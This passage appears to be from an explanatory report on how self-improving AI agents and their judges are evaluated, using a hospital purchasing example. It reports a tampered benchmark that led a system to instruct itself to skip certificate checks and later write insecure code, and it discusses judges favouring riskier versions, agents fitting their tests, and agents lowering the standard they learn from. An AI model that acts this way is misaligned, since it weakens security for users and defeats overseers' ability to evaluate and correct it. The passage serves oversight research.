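June's agent scores 4 points higher than January's under either judge, and June's judge scores both agents 12 points higher than January's judge does. So only 4 of the 16 points came from the change in agent.

The table shows that the judge changed, but not which version was right. January's judge may have been rejecting good orders, in which case June's more lenient judge is better. Testing both versions on cases with known answers can settle this. If June's judge approves more of the good orders and still catches as many planted mistakes, the change was an improvement.

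For a longer series of versions, Gong and colleagues recommend measuring each change to the agent with the same fixed test:

change in risk = risk of the new version on the fixed test − risk of the old version on the same test

A fixed test of this kind is a reference check because neither the agent nor the judge can alter it. It can go out of date as agents fail in new ways, so Gong and colleagues suggest keeping the old tests when adding new ones and running some versions of the agent on both.

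A reference check can also show whether the judge favours the wrong updates. Gong and colleagues give an example with two proposed versions of an agent, one that takes harmful actions 10 per cent of the time and another that takes them 30 per cent of the time. If the judge always picks the second, it raises the risk 10 percentage points above the average of the two, even though it wrote neither proposal. To measure this, the hospital has to keep the versions that the judge rejected.

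The reference needs protection too. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that rewrites both its agent and its own method of improvement. Tasks in a tampered benchmark used certificates that no outside authority had issued, and the system responded by adding a standing instruction to skip checking website certificates. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. So correcting a bad reference check doesn't undo what the agent learned from it.

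### Replacing a judge by a fixed test

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, built a system in which agents and their judges improve together. The name combines a theoretical program that rewrites itself with the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, by which species have to keep adapting because their competitors do. The system replaces a judge as follows:

1. It divides the search for better agents into periods. Within a period, one frozen judge scores all the agents.
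2. Meanwhile, it develops rival judges and tests them on cases with known answers, such as mathematical proofs that people have graded.
3. At the end of the period, a rival takes over only if it scores higher on that test than the current judge. A tie keeps the current judge in place.
4. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old judge, so that old and new standards don't mix.

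The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each judge's accuracy, near the bottom of the range that its results support, so a judge is less likely to win through a short run of luck. With the 5 per cent cut-off the team used in one experiment, a judge that was right on 9 of 10 cases would count as about 64 per cent accurate, and one that was right on 85 of 100 as about 78 per cent.

If every estimate is within 3 points of a judge's true score on the test, a replacement can be at most 6 points worse than the old judge, because the replacement's estimate may be 3 points too high and the old judge's 3 points too low. This limit applies only to accuracy on the test, so a judge could pass and still be poor at cases unlike those in it.

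The clearest results come from programming, where test programs can check the final product without a judge's opinion. On DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, the team added a learned code reviewer to the usual tests during the search. The resulting agent solved 82.1 per cent of tasks not used in the search, compared with 75.0 per cent for an agent from a search with fixed evaluation. On Polyglot, another programming benchmark, the scores were closer, at 71.7 and 69.9 per cent respectively.

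The results for scientific papers are harder to interpret, because four AI reviewers decided which papers were good. At a similar search cost, they accepted on average 38.8 per cent of papers by the new system's writer and 21.8 per cent of those by the writer from the fixed-evaluator search. One reviewer came from the new system, but the advantage remains without it, at 42.0 against 25.7 per cent. The reviewers also disagreed widely, accepting between 1 and 64 per cent of the same writer's papers, and no person read any of them.

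For proofs, the new system loses part of its advantage when its own grader is left off the panel. With that grader, the best new agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system people designed for the task and 3.73 for the fixed-evaluator search. Without it, the scores were 4.03, 4.08 and 3.60. The standard errors that Iacob and colleagues report for these averages are about 0.4 or more, so the differences may be due to chance.

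In two of the experiments, on papers and on DeepSWE, new judges faced another requirement besides the fixed test. The system collected work that the old judge had accepted and rewarded new judges for rejecting it. This corrected a fault in paper review. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones, while the new reviewer accepted both at about the same rate.

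However, the correction assumes that the old judge was wrong to accept those papers, and nobody checked whether it was. The new reviewer accepted 32 per cent of a set of papers, while people had accepted half, so it treated the two kinds of paper equally partly by being too strict with human authors. It also agreed with the human decisions 80 per cent of the time, less often than the lenient reviewer did. A hospital that used this method would have to check the old judge's approvals before teaching a new judge to overturn them.

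### How often researchers make these checks

Most research on self-improving AI has weaker checks than these. In the census by Chen and colleagues, many studies did not test the result on unused tasks, and most did not audit repeated runs. Testing on unused tasks guards against an agent that merely fits its tests, and auditing repeated runs guards against relying on one lucky result.

The census also covered 26 studies that claimed to have improved the method of improvement itself. Of these, 23 reported some comparison, but only 4 started the old and new methods from the same point with the same budget. Otherwise, a better result may come from a better starting agent or more computing time. The hospital should control for both when it replaces a judge that trains the agent. It can train two copies of the same agent for the same number of rounds, one with each judge, and compare them on the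 fixed test.

A test can also be too narrow. Chen and colleagues mention a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task it was supposed to learn.

Some of these failures are preventable. The census paper cites experiments by Sun and colleagues with a procedure that limits how test data can be reused to decide which changes to keep. Under existing methods, up to 20.7 per cent of the changes the system accepted were not real improvements, while under the new procedure it accepted no such changes.

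### Does the top level escape review?

An objection to this arrangement comes from work on how AI systems could learn norms, meaning standards of good conduct that people can't write down completely. In this view, people teach a system by correcting it, and any part of what they teach may be wrong, including their instructions on how to use corrections. A separate level that does the correcting can correct everything except itself, and adding another level above it only changes which part can't be corrected. The alternative is a single system in which every part can be corrected, including the way it weighs feedback.

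In the hospital's case, the objection is that nobody corrects the tribunal's idea of a regrettable purchase, which it uses to correct the agent. If the tribunal gives too little weight to late deliveries, the agent will learn to do the same, and every verdict will be consistent with that mistake.

One reply is that separation only limits who may change the evaluator. Gong and colleagues want approval of a new evaluator to stay with an authority that the proposed update can't modify or replace. This stops the agent from rewriting the standard, but a surgeon can still complain that $20,000 is too little for a postponed operation, and the hospital can still change the figure.

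Merging judge and learner in a single system also creates a problem, because an agent that can correct the standard it learns from can reduce its regret by lowering that standard. The designers would have to decide which corrections may come from the agent, and that decision is a form of separation between judge and learner.

The objection still has some force, because the hospital has to hold something fixed whenever it tests the rest. The Red Queen Gödel Machine has the same limit, since it can replace its judges but not the human grades it tests them with. But the hospital can change what it holds fixed. It can keep the answer key fixed while it tests a new judge, then ask the surgeons and the purchasing department to look for errors in the key before the next test.
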